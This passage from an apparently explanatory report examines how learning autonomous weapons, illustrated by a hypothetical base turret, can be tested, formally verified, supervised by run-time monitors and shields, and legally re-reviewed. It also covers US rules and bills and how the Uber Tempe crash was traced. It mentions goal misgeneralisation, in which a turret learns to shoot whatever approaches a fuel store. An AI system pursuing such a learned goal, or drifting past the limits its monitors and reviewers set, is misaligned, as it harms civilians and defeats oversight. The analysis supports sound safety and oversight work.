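The bound applies only to the program that was tested. Butler and Finelli treat each repaired program as a new member of a series. On that approach, the 30,000 failure-free trials of version 4 can't be counted as trials of version 5, however small the change to the weights.

Repeating all the tests after an update is not always technically necessary, even where the rules require it. The makers can run the old and new versions on 30,000 independently sampled recordings of friendly aircraft and compare the outputs, without anyone having to label the right answers. If the versions never disagree, the same arithmetic shows with 95% confidence that they differ on fewer than 1 in 10,000 such recordings. Adding this to the old version's bound of 1 in 10,000 limits the new version's failure rate to 2 in 10,000. Confidence in the combined limit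 is at least 90%, because either of the two 95% bounds could be wrong. The method does not work if the update was meant to change the turret's behaviour, because the outputs will then differ and people will have to judge which version was right.

A turret that keeps learning has no fixed $p$ to estimate. Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate that varies over time would take even more testing to measure, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest.

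The formula also assumes that the objects at the base resemble a random sample of those in the trials. Distribution shift can break that assumption by accident, and an enemy will break it deliberately. Suppose that in trials the turret overlooks only 1 hostile drone in 10,000, because it mistakes drones with a certain wing shape for birds. Once the enemy discovers this, he can build every drone with that wing shape, and the turret will overlook all of them even though its program hasn't changed.

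Statistical sampling can be used to test how a fixed turret responds to friendly traffic, because the base can record that traffic for a few months and draw its trials from the recordings. IDA, a research centre that provides analysis to the Pentagon, argues that sampling will not work for autonomous systems even without an adversary, because nobody is likely to know how often each situation will arise. That is too sweeping for friendly traffic around a fixed turret, but it is right for hostile drones, since past attacks are a poor sample of what the enemy will try after studying the turret.

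IDA suggests searching efficiently for situations in which a system fails. At the base, a team could play the enemy and change wing shapes, speeds and angles until the turret makes a mistake. This is much better than random trials at finding faults that an enemy could exploit. But if the team finds nothing in 30,000 attempts, it cannot quote the $3/n$ bound, because it did not draw its cases at random. A supplier therefore needs random trials to estimate ordinary error rates and a deliberate search to find weak points.

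### What a proof can cover

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a stated condition for every input in a given range, instead of testing a sample of inputs. The best-known example for neural networks comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds, and scores five kinds of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

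In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that proves statements about such networks. They proved that one network always advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The proof covers every combination of the five input numbers within the stated ranges, including combinations that no tester would have tried.

Each network has 300 internal units. A unit adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive ("on") or zero if it is not ("off"). Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so a verifier has to check enormous groups of patterns at once.

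A toy network shows how. Its inputs $x$ and $y$ are a radar's and a camera's estimates of an object's size, both between 0 and 1, and its output measures their disagreement:

$$\max(0,\,x-y) + \max(0,\,y-x).$$

The makers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Taken separately, each of the two terms can reach 1, so a quick estimate gives a limit of 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is at least $y$, the second term is zero and the total is at most 1. If $x$ is smaller, the first term is zero and the total is again at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so the output never exceeds 1.5. Real verifiers use estimates where possible and split only when necessary, but the number of splits can still grow extremely fast. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no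 known method solves all cases in a reasonable time as networks grow.

Some of the proofs took minutes, and one took about two days for a single network. For another condition, the researchers found a counterexample, an input for which the network gives advice that the condition forbids. Engineers can examine that input and correct the network.

Proofs about a network's answers do not guarantee safe flights. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks together with a model of the moving aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly and an intruder that only flies straight, and still found cases in which the aircraft collide. The networks were an early research prototype, so the result doesn't show whether the version for real aircraft is safe, but it does show that individually sensible answers can together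 lead to a collision. A network can also violate a condition proved for it, as Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed, if the proof assumed exact arithmetic and the computer rounds its numbers.

Verification has advanced a long way since 2017. ACAS Xu became a standard benchmark in the field's annual competition, where the best programs solve nearly every ACAS Xu problem in under two minutes. By 2025 they could also handle some image networks with millions of weights, but they usually proved only that small changes to the pixels of one picture would not change its label. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) say only that techniques for verifying certain AI behaviours are improving. No published proof appears to cover how a large language model will interpret a commander's orders.

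Size is one obstacle to proving that the turret's recogniser labels images correctly. Another is that such a proof needs a description of the set of images it covers. "Near and approaching from the left" can be written as ranges of distances and angles, but nobody can write down the set of all images that show a medical helicopter. The makers can more easily prove something about the code around the network. For example, a few hand-written lines could block the firing signal whenever the barrel points towards the town, and engineers could prove that they always do so, whatever the network outputs. The proof would still depend on the sensor measuring the barrel's direction correctly.

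### What undecidability rules out

Some writers go further and conclude from computer science that nobody can ever predict what a sufficiently complex program will do. The argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

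The same reasoning shows that no checker can read any weapon's control program and always report correctly whether it would ever fire at a friendly aircraft. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a control program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would never fire if the result was "it will fire", and would fire at a friendly aircraft if the result was "it never will". The checker would be wrong in both cases.

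This rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all possible programs. It still allows people to prove that a particular program is safe, as the ACAS Xu proofs illustrate, and to build a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". A procurement office can refuse to buy any program that gets that answer.

The theorems also concern programs with unlimited memory. A turret's computer has a fixed memory, and a simple frozen network computes each answer in a fixed number of steps, so someone could in principle check every input, but in practice there are too many. Five inputs of 32 bits each have about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$ combinations, and checking a billion a second would take more than $10^{31}$ years. The obstacle is the amount of computation, which better methods can reduce, as Katz and colleagues did by covering whole ranges of inputs at once.

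In 2014 Matthias Englert, Sandra Siebert and Martin Ziegler applied undecidability to lethal autonomous weapons. They constructed a situation in which a robot must choose between two actions. One is clearly better morally, but which one depends on whether some arbitrary program will ever stop, and no algorithm can choose correctly in every such case. They admit that the situation is artificial. Their result has little bearing on a turret whose makers only want to know how it responds to a bounded set of sensor readings. Those makers mostly lack knowledge of the town, the weather and the enemy.

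### Testing at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense commonly rates new technology on a readiness scale from 1 to 9. Browne and Bailey argue that an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The exact formula above supports their concern, since a single demonstration without failure is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. They want the department to judge AI on additional criteria, including the quality of its data, and warn that building statistical confidence may take thousands of simulated sorties. Their framework leaves decision-makers to determine how many failures are acceptable.

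Two recent reports from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, give some idea of what happens in practice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, records 378 AI uses that the department had reported by February. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each, and the projects included automatic target recognition.

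According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials on six of the ten projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. Those on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, which the principles encourage. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage.

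The six teams that reported risks may deserve credit, since a team that looks for risks will usually find some. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because an unmonitored system may meet conditions unlike those in its trials without anyone noticing. GAO hand-picked the ten projects, so we cannot use them to estimate how common this is across all 378. Even in a random sample, three in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%.

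Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division for responsible AI, which should help such teams, had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were unfinished in April. The department's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

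GAO's other report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), covers the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts there in May 2025. The report lists 30 authorised civilian positions in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) puts the number before the cuts at 126, although the positions in GAO's table for May 2025 add up to 89. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year.

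Defense News reports that in February 2026 that list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route that skips some of the usual steps in buying weapons. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. Its staff warned that the armed services could use such pathways to avoid legally required operational tests. Staff also told GAO that they now cover more programmes, often outside their own fields. The reorganisation closed the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies.

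These figures cover weapons of every kind, most of which may contain no learned component. Programmes also left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed tests, and the services can test weapons the office does not oversee. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. It also reported a greater risk of undetected faults, but did not confirm that any had reached troops. Still, learning systems need sceptical review more than most weapons do, including checks on whether the supplier's 30,000 clean passes were simulated and whether they all took place in good weather.

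Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," and his memo on the test office projected savings of $300 million a year. In January he argued that the danger of moving too slowly on military AI outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment". He has a point, because soldiers have to fight with the weapons they have while they wait for a perfect one.

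The case for skipping the trials depends on how often the new turret would wrongly fire at friendly aircraft, which is what the trials would measure. In an invented example, four hostile drones attack the base each month, and its old guns stop half of them. The new turret would stop nine in ten. It could arrive now, under Hegseth's push for speed, or 25 months later, after 30,000 trial flights. Over those 25 months, early delivery would prevent 40 hits on the base, but 50,000 friendly aircraft would also pass. If the turret wrongly fires at 1 in 10,000 of them, early delivery would lead to five wrongful shots, which many commanders would accept. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, it would lead to 50, which few would accept.

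A shorter test would still provide much of the evidence needed to tell the two rates apart. Over 3,000 flights, which take 75 days, a turret with the worse rate has only a 5% chance of a clean record, while one with the better rate has a 74% chance. Georgetown University's Owen Daniels, quoted by Military Times, says responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI.

GAO had made a similar case in December 2025, in a report on testing policy for weapons in general. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, GAO found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development, and that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and part of five more. The Navy rejected the remaining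 one, which called for its test plans to formalise continuing input from the weapons' users, because it believes its existing policy covers this.

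## Limiting what a fielded system may learn

Trials give a commander evidence about one version of a program. If the turret also has to handle new kinds of hostile drone, its designers can freeze the program and accept that it will become outdated, replace it now and then with a newer, tested version, or let it learn in use while simpler software limits what it can do.

Civil aviation regulators have so far preferred frozen programs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval and excludes online learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays as engineers approved it, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Freezing is a fairly minor drawback for an airline, because mountains and runways don't adapt to its software, but it is a more serious one for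 the base, whose enemy studies its software for weaknesses.

As a compromise, developers can retrain the program in batches and test each new version before it controls anything. They can run the new version in shadow mode, where it receives live radar data and logs what it would have done while the old version still directs the gun. Staff then review every object on which the two versions disagreed. If no attacks occur during a month of shadow mode, the logs show how the new version treats friendly traffic but not how it would respond to an attack. The crew should also be able to switch back to the old version if the new one performs badly.

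This method depends on thorough testing between versions. If the developers send out a new program every night after a ten-minute check, the result isn't very different from a turret that learns on its own.

### A monitor with a simple job

Run-time assurance lets a program that nobody has fully verified control a machine, while a smaller, verified program checks what the first is about to do and overrides it if necessary. In the basic design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a switch chooses between a complex controller, which normally runs the machine, and a simple backup. Engineers have to verify only the backup and the switch, so they can let the complex controller change.

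The best-known system of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. Its computer uses the aircraft's position, speed and attitude to predict the path of one standard escape maneuver, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g. It then compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. As long as the maneuver would clear the ground by a set margin, the pilot notices nothing. When the margin is about to run out, the computer flies the maneuver and then returns control to the pilot.

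A rough calculation shows why it has to predict. For an aircraft diving at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$ that takes $t$ seconds to roll upright and then pulls $n$ g, the height lost is about

$$\Delta h \approx v\,t\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{g(n-1)}.$$

In a 30° dive at 250 metres a second, the aircraft loses about 190 metres during a 1.5-second roll and another 210 during a 5 g pull-up. A monitor that waited until the aircraft was 200 metres above the ground would take over too late. The monitor must therefore check whether the backup can still succeed, not just whether the aircraft has crossed a limit.

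The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. One was a student who blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016, and the system pulled the F-16 out of a steep dive. This evidence is unusually good because it comes from real emergencies, though in them the system was overriding human pilots. The escape calculation doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving, so it should also protect against a learned program's mistakes. The X-62A, which flew the dogfights described earlier, has automatic limits that return control to the safety pilot.

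Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described a shield that sits between a learning program and the machine it controls. Engineers specify what must never happen and model how the surroundings can respond. An algorithm then works out which actions could lead to a forbidden state. The shield replaces those actions and lets the rest through. In the team's simulations, shielded programs avoided the forbidden states even while learning, and some learned faster than unshielded ones. The shield is guaranteed to prevent forbidden states only if the model of the surroundings is right.

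Nathaniel Hamilton and colleagues found that programs trained with a safety monitor could come to depend on it. If the monitor always stops a program at the boundary, training does little to teach the program to stay away from it. Crews should count how often the monitor steps in, because a rising number may be the first sign that learning has gone wrong.

At the base, the monitor would be most useful for protecting the town. If the barrel can swing at 60° a second and a burst lasts half a second, the barrel could move 30° during the burst. The monitor would have to block any burst that begins within 30° of the town while the barrel is swinging towards it. Within that limit, the learning program could change its aim and timing in any way without firing towards the town.

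### A wrongful shot inside every limit

The friendly drone with the broken transmitter flies in from the north at 23:00. It is inside the permitted sector, within range, and moving at a normal speed for a small drone. When the turret shoots it down, no round goes towards the town and no motor exceeds its limit, so a monitor that works perfectly still allows the mistaken shot.

Auto GCAS avoids this problem because it has a map of the ground that doesn't depend on the pilot's judgement. The turret has no such map of friendly drones, but the base could give the monitor something similar, such as a list of planned flights, and block fire at any object that matches an entry. That would probably have saved the friendly drone. It would not protect the hobbyist, who files no flight plan, and an enemy who learned the schedule could imitate a delivery. A monitor can catch a wrong classification only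 when it has independent information that contradicts the classification. A second neural network trained on similar data would be a poor source of such information.

The turret also has no backup action as safe as pulling up. Holding fire spares friendly aircraft, but if the object is hostile, the crew may die.

Designers can at least limit the damage from a wrong classification. If the turret has to stop after five shots until a soldier has looked at the results, a newly learned error can cause at most five wrongful shots before someone can notice it. But the crew would want to remove that limit during a raid by thirty drones, which is also when the turret would be learning fastest.

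Engineers could also limit the learning itself. In the earlier illustration, unreported errors gradually lowered the match score that the turret required before firing. Engineers could set a floor at 0.95, the value used in the trials, so that missing reports could never make the turret fire more readily than it did then. This works if the recogniser that produces the score stays frozen, but if its weights are changing too, a score of 0.95 may no longer mean what it did in the trials.

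### When a weapon becomes a new weapon

Lawyers who review new weapons face the same problem. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The treaty prescribes no procedure, and only a handful of states are publicly known to carry out such reviews. The United States does so, though it is not a party to the treaty.

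A traditional weapons review mostly concerns the weapon itself, such as whether it causes unnecessary suffering. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon must also consider the law of targeting, because the machine performs tasks that soldiers used to perform. They need a standard for how well it must perform them, and one proposal is that it should do at least as well as a trained human operator. If the weapon learns, the reviewers must also be confident that it will keep meeting the standard.

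To settle the matter before deployment, they would have to anticipate what the turret might encounter, how each event would change its program, and whether every resulting behaviour would be lawful. Legal scholars who have examined weapons that learn in use think this may be technically infeasible except for the most tightly constrained systems. Much of the literature therefore favours further reviews during service. Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi suggested in 2021 that a state should certify a learning weapon for a limited set of scenarios. Its developers would then monitor it and report to regulators, who could evaluate it again.

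There is a reasonable legal basis for reviewing a weapon again after it learns. The ICRC and the states known to conduct reviews generally treat a weapon as new if somebody has modified it in a legally significant way, and it is hard to see why it should matter whether the change came from a person or from the weapon's own learning. But Article 36 is meant to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield. If a turret learns while fighting in May and is reviewed in June, it has already fought with a program that no lawyer had assessed.

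Later reviews can remain preventive if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next. Let $R(\theta, m)$ be the set of behaviours the turret could reach from its current parameters $\theta$ after $m$ more learning steps, and let $L$ be the set of lawful behaviours. The reviewers then have to establish that

$$R(\theta, m) \subseteq L.$$

This is manageable for the turret that adjusts only its firing threshold, which falls by at most 0.0001 per shot. If the reviewers accept any threshold of 0.94 or higher, they can let a turret that starts at 0.95 fire 100 shots before they check it again. They should schedule checks by the number of shots rather than by weeks, because the turret could fire a month's expected shots in one night.

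Nobody has a comparable bound for a recogniser with millions of changing weights. Engineers can limit how far the weights move, but a small change may still alter how the recogniser classifies a rare kind of aircraft. The condition seems to push designers towards systems that adjust a few well-understood numbers, or back to frozen programs and tested batches. In 2018 the Office of the US Secretary of Defense similarly recommended software that would confine the most demanding adaptive systems to "allowable, predictable, and recoverable behaviors".

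Medical regulators already use a version of this arrangement. A manufacturer can submit a plan to the US Food and Drug Administration that describes the changes it expects to make to an AI device, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The manufacturer chooses these changes, however, whereas the enemy's actions would shape some of what a turret learns in use.

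Reviewing the turrets in the field would also be hard. A lawyer and a software engineer would have to reach the base, possibly under fire, and then do the same at every other base, since each turret would have learned from different events. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention research on weapons that report their own modifications, so that users know when a new review may be necessary. Software can easily report that its weights have changed, but it is much harder to compute whether the change matters legally.

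### Better means with new risks

One way to avoid constant legal reviews is to distinguish optimisation from modification. A weapon optimises when it finds a better way to reach a fixed goal, and modifies its behaviour when the change goes beyond efficiency. A turret that learns to fire slightly ahead of a moving drone still shoots the same drones, only more accurately. On this view, the turret needs no new legal review, but it would need one if it began shooting at vehicles.

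The distinction is inadequate when a more effective method creates new risks. The turret might learn to open fire at 1,800 metres instead of 600, because distant drones fly straighter. Its goal would be unchanged and fewer hostile drones would get through, but wreckage that used to fall inside the fence would land on a road that farmers use.

Scholars who propose the distinction anticipate this, and count a change as optimisation only if it does not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. In their example, a weapon must not learn to engage targets closer to civilians than its first review assumed, even if that would make it more likely to hit. Under this condition, the longer-range tactic counts as a modification and needs a review.

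That is a sensible result, but deciding whether the turret needs a review now means finding out whether its new tactic has raised the risk to civilians, which is much of what the review would examine. Choosing triggers that a machine can measure avoids this problem. If the first review was based on a maximum range of 1,000 metres, the monitor can block longer shots and alert the reviewers to each attempt. But no instrument gives a similar warning when the turret becomes slightly more likely to mistake a friendly drone for a hostile one.

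Keeping the reward function fixed also doesn't ensure that a system pursues the intended goal. Designers can leave the function unchanged for years without noticing goal misgeneralisation, in which the system has learned a different goal. If a turret has learned to shoot whatever approaches the fuel store, rather than only attackers, further learning will make it better at doing so.

William Boothby, a British lawyer who writes on weapons law, looks instead at the direction of the change. He thinks it would be acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians and other protected people or objects more reliably, but unlawful for it to learn to loosen limits that its makers had set to reflect the law of targeting. For changes between these two, he wants tests to establish how the learning is constrained and whether all its possible outcomes would comply with the law.

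This asymmetry is attractive because it matches what most people fear, and it is easy to build for a single threshold. The turret's required match score could rise freely but never fall below 0.95. An enemy could exploit that by arranging false reports of errors until the turret stopped firing. That may raise no problem under Boothby's test, but it would matter a great deal to the crew.

Retraining a recogniser can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Suppose that retraining on more helicopter recordings cuts wrongful shots at medical helicopters from 10 to 2 per 10,000 passes, but raises those at hobbyists' quadcopters from 10 to 30. If 500 helicopters and 1,000 quadcopters pass in a year, the expected number of wrongful shots at helicopters falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the number at quadcopters rises from 1 to 3. The turret now fires about twice as many wrongful shots but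 is much less likely to kill anyone by mistake. Most reviewers would probably welcome the change, but it does not fall neatly on the permitted side of Boothby's line, and someone has to weigh the risk to helicopters against the risk to quadcopters.

### Retesting under US rules

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines for reducing the likelihood and consequences of failures in weapons with autonomous functions. When a weapon changes after its first operational tests, including through machine learning, the directive requires further testing to make sure that its critical safety features still work. Testers must also look for new operating states and examine how the weapon behaves in them.

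These provisions suit software that arrives in numbered releases but are awkward for a turret that adjusts itself after every confirmed kill. A strict reading would require new tests after each adjustment, effectively banning online learning. On a looser reading, the turret has not entered a new operating state, because it still searches, tracks and fires as before, even though it now fires at slightly different objects.

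The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the directive's most recent update to January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews because AI is developing so quickly. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive.

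CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the order puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. It argues that the revision should explicitly cover the software that selects targets and directs weapons, since officials still tend to think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition. Covering this software also matters for learning, because if the base's command program learns to assign different targets, a turret with frozen weights will fire at different things, and retesting only the turret won't reveal why.

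Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been trying to reduce repeated checks, particularly for counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo Hegseth signed on 28 September bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. It also calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days after reviewers receive the information they need. The memo requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

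This makes sense for a gun that has not changed since another service tested it. But for a learning turret it has the same weakness as the distinction between optimisation and modification, because officials may need the review to find out whether a change has created new risk. Ten days might be enough to assess a frozen program with a thorough trial record, but it seems very short for judging everything a program could learn.

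### Three bills in the Senate

U.S. senators introduced three bills in 2026 that would put some of these rules into law. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would make each approval of an autonomous weapon valid for three years. Changes made after the first operational tests, and any new operating state, would need appropriate testing as the Pentagon's chief tester directs. Tests would have to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior" and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it misbehaves.

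The bill would also extend an existing approval to any "substantially similar variant" of a weapon. It provides no measure of similarity, so it is unclear whether a turret that has learned for six months would still qualify. The base's turret would probably be exempt from these requirements anyway, because the bill excludes weapons that work under an operator's supervision and fire only at military objects to stop sudden or massed attacks.

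Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, deals more directly with self-modification. It would require built-in limits on a weapon's permitted actions, targets, area, time and context, which the weapon could not "expand or modify without explicit human authorization". This is stricter than Boothby's approach, because narrowing the limits also counts as modifying them. A variant of an approved weapon would need a new review if its algorithms, or the countermeasures expected from the enemy, differed materially from the original's. The condition on countermeasures is a good one, because a new enemy tactic can make an old approval unreliable even when the program hasn't changed.

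Schiff's bill also exempts supervised defences of bases from advance review, unless their field of fire includes densely populated areas. The ban on a system changing its own limits would apply either way, but it would miss a common kind of drift. If a turret permitted to target only hostile drones starts to classify delivery drones as hostile, they become targets without any change to its list of permitted targets.

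The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), Kirsten Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Senate, would ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions that include supervised defences of bases against sudden or massed attacks. At least 30 days before fielding an excepted weapon, the Pentagon would have to certify that the weapon meets the bill's conditions and report any substantial change to its algorithms since an earlier certification. This certification would not by itself catch what the weapon learned after fielding, but the bill separately requires continuous monitoring. Congress could authorise other autonomous weapons one at a time, for three years, if the Pentagon explained, among other things, how it would prevent "flash wars".

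Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They may then get a hearing more easily, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.

### Beijing, Paris and Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2018 China gave the talks a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon with five basic characteristics: it is lethal, it works without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it evolves, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its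 abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

No other major power had described the danger of field learning so plainly. But if the definition requires all five characteristics, hardly any weapon will meet it. The base's turret has an off switch, so it would fall outside the definition however much it learned. On that reading, a state could support a ban on such weapons and still build almost anything it wanted. In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which it described in much the same terms, and acceptable ones, which stay under human control.

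In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee described a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, especially those for engaging targets, beyond a set framework and without any assessment by human commanders. The committee opposed such weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under certain conditions. In 2022 France and several other European states proposed banning weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons.

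The French definition is more useful than the Chinese one because it can apply to a weapon that has an off switch. It allows learning within a framework that people have set, much as run-time assurance does. But it has the same gap as Schiff's bill, because a trained network can start treating a new kind of object as a target without any change to a written rule.

The ICRC's 2021 proposal avoids that gap because it would rule out any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, whether or not the weapon learns. States would still have to agree on how predictable the effects must be. A turret that adjusts one threshold between known limits might be allowed, while one that retrains its whole recogniser overnight probably would not.

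The Geneva group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Its mandate ran until the treaty's review conference in November 2026. By 2025 its working draft described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. This definition is much closer to the American one than to China's, and it covers weapons whether or not they learn. In 2023 the group had agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A monitor can enforce limits on time, area and the number of shots, but a limit on types of target depends on the turret's recogniser, which is the part that learning is most likely to change.

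## Tracing an unforeseen action to its source

The base's turret shoots down the friendly drone with the broken transmitter a week after the developers update the turret's program. Tracing the shot means finding which rule, data, update, input or human decision caused it. The remedy depends on the cause, since retraining the program won't help if the commander's order was at fault. An inquiry would have to consider at least nine possible sources.

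| Possible source | At the base | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The target definition has no exception for failed transmitters | Requirements and written rules |
| Training data | Someone labelled delivery drones as hostile | Stored recordings and labels |
| Random variation in training | Another run on the same data would have given a program that held fire | Repeated training runs |
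| Later update | The new version gives this drone a higher match score | Both versions, run on the same recording |
| Sensor fault | Dirt on the camera hides the drone's markings | Raw images, maintenance records |
| Order | The commander chose automatic fire on a night with friendly flights | Command log |
| Operator | The crew had time to override and did not | Video of the crew, testimony |
| Enemy | A false signal made the drone look like an attacker | Radio recordings |
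| Another system | The command program never passed on the flight plan | Network logs |

The legal scholar Marta Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, discusses most of these for weapons and self-driving cars. She separates faulty algorithms from faulty labels because a contractor may have supplied the labels without the programmers knowing of the errors.

### Several causes at once

Suppose the new version gave the drone a match score of 0.96, and the old version would have given it 0.93, below the firing threshold of 0.95. Without the update, the turret would not have fired. It also would not have fired if the transmitter had worked, or if the target definition had made an exception for failed transmitters. If the commander had required the crew to approve each shot, they would probably have checked the flight plan. Under lawyers' but-for test, a condition is a cause if the result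 would not have happened without it. All four conditions meet this test, so the shot has no single source.

The but-for test can also miss real causes. Suppose the camera was also dirty, and the dirt alone would have pushed the old version's score above 0.95. Neither undoing the update nor cleaning the camera would then have prevented the shot on its own, so neither the update nor the dirt passes the test, although doing both would have saved the drone. Investigators therefore have to test changes in combination, and nine sources that may each be present or absent make 512 combinations.

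### Logs and replay in Tempe

The best public model for such an inquiry is a civilian crash investigation. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline in steps as short as a tenth of a second.

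The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. For about the next four seconds, it switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but a rule meant to prevent sharp reactions to false alarms then delayed braking for one second. Uber had also designed the car not to brake hard if hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, so it only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and it hit her at about 39 mph.

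Uber gave the investigators a playback of the sensor data, and they checked the car's movements against separate recorders that Volvo had built into it. They also used other records to check what people said. The safety driver told them she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction for the previous 19 minutes. A streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip, and a camera showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash.

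Investigators also returned to the site at the same time of night and found the road much easier to see than in the car's video. A police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The woman appears in the video only about two seconds before impact, so someone relying on the video alone could conclude that nobody could have seen her sooner.

Three of the investigation's comparisons work like but-for tests.

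| What could have been different | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The safety driver watches the road | Crash avoided or less severe | Video, sight lines and tests at the site |
| Volvo's emergency braking stays on | Crash avoided in 17 of 20 simulated variations, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three | Volvo's simulation, which assumed ideal sensors |
| The car runs Uber's software of September 2018 | Controlled braking more than four seconds before impact | Uber's replay of the crash data |

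Volvo's system was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems.

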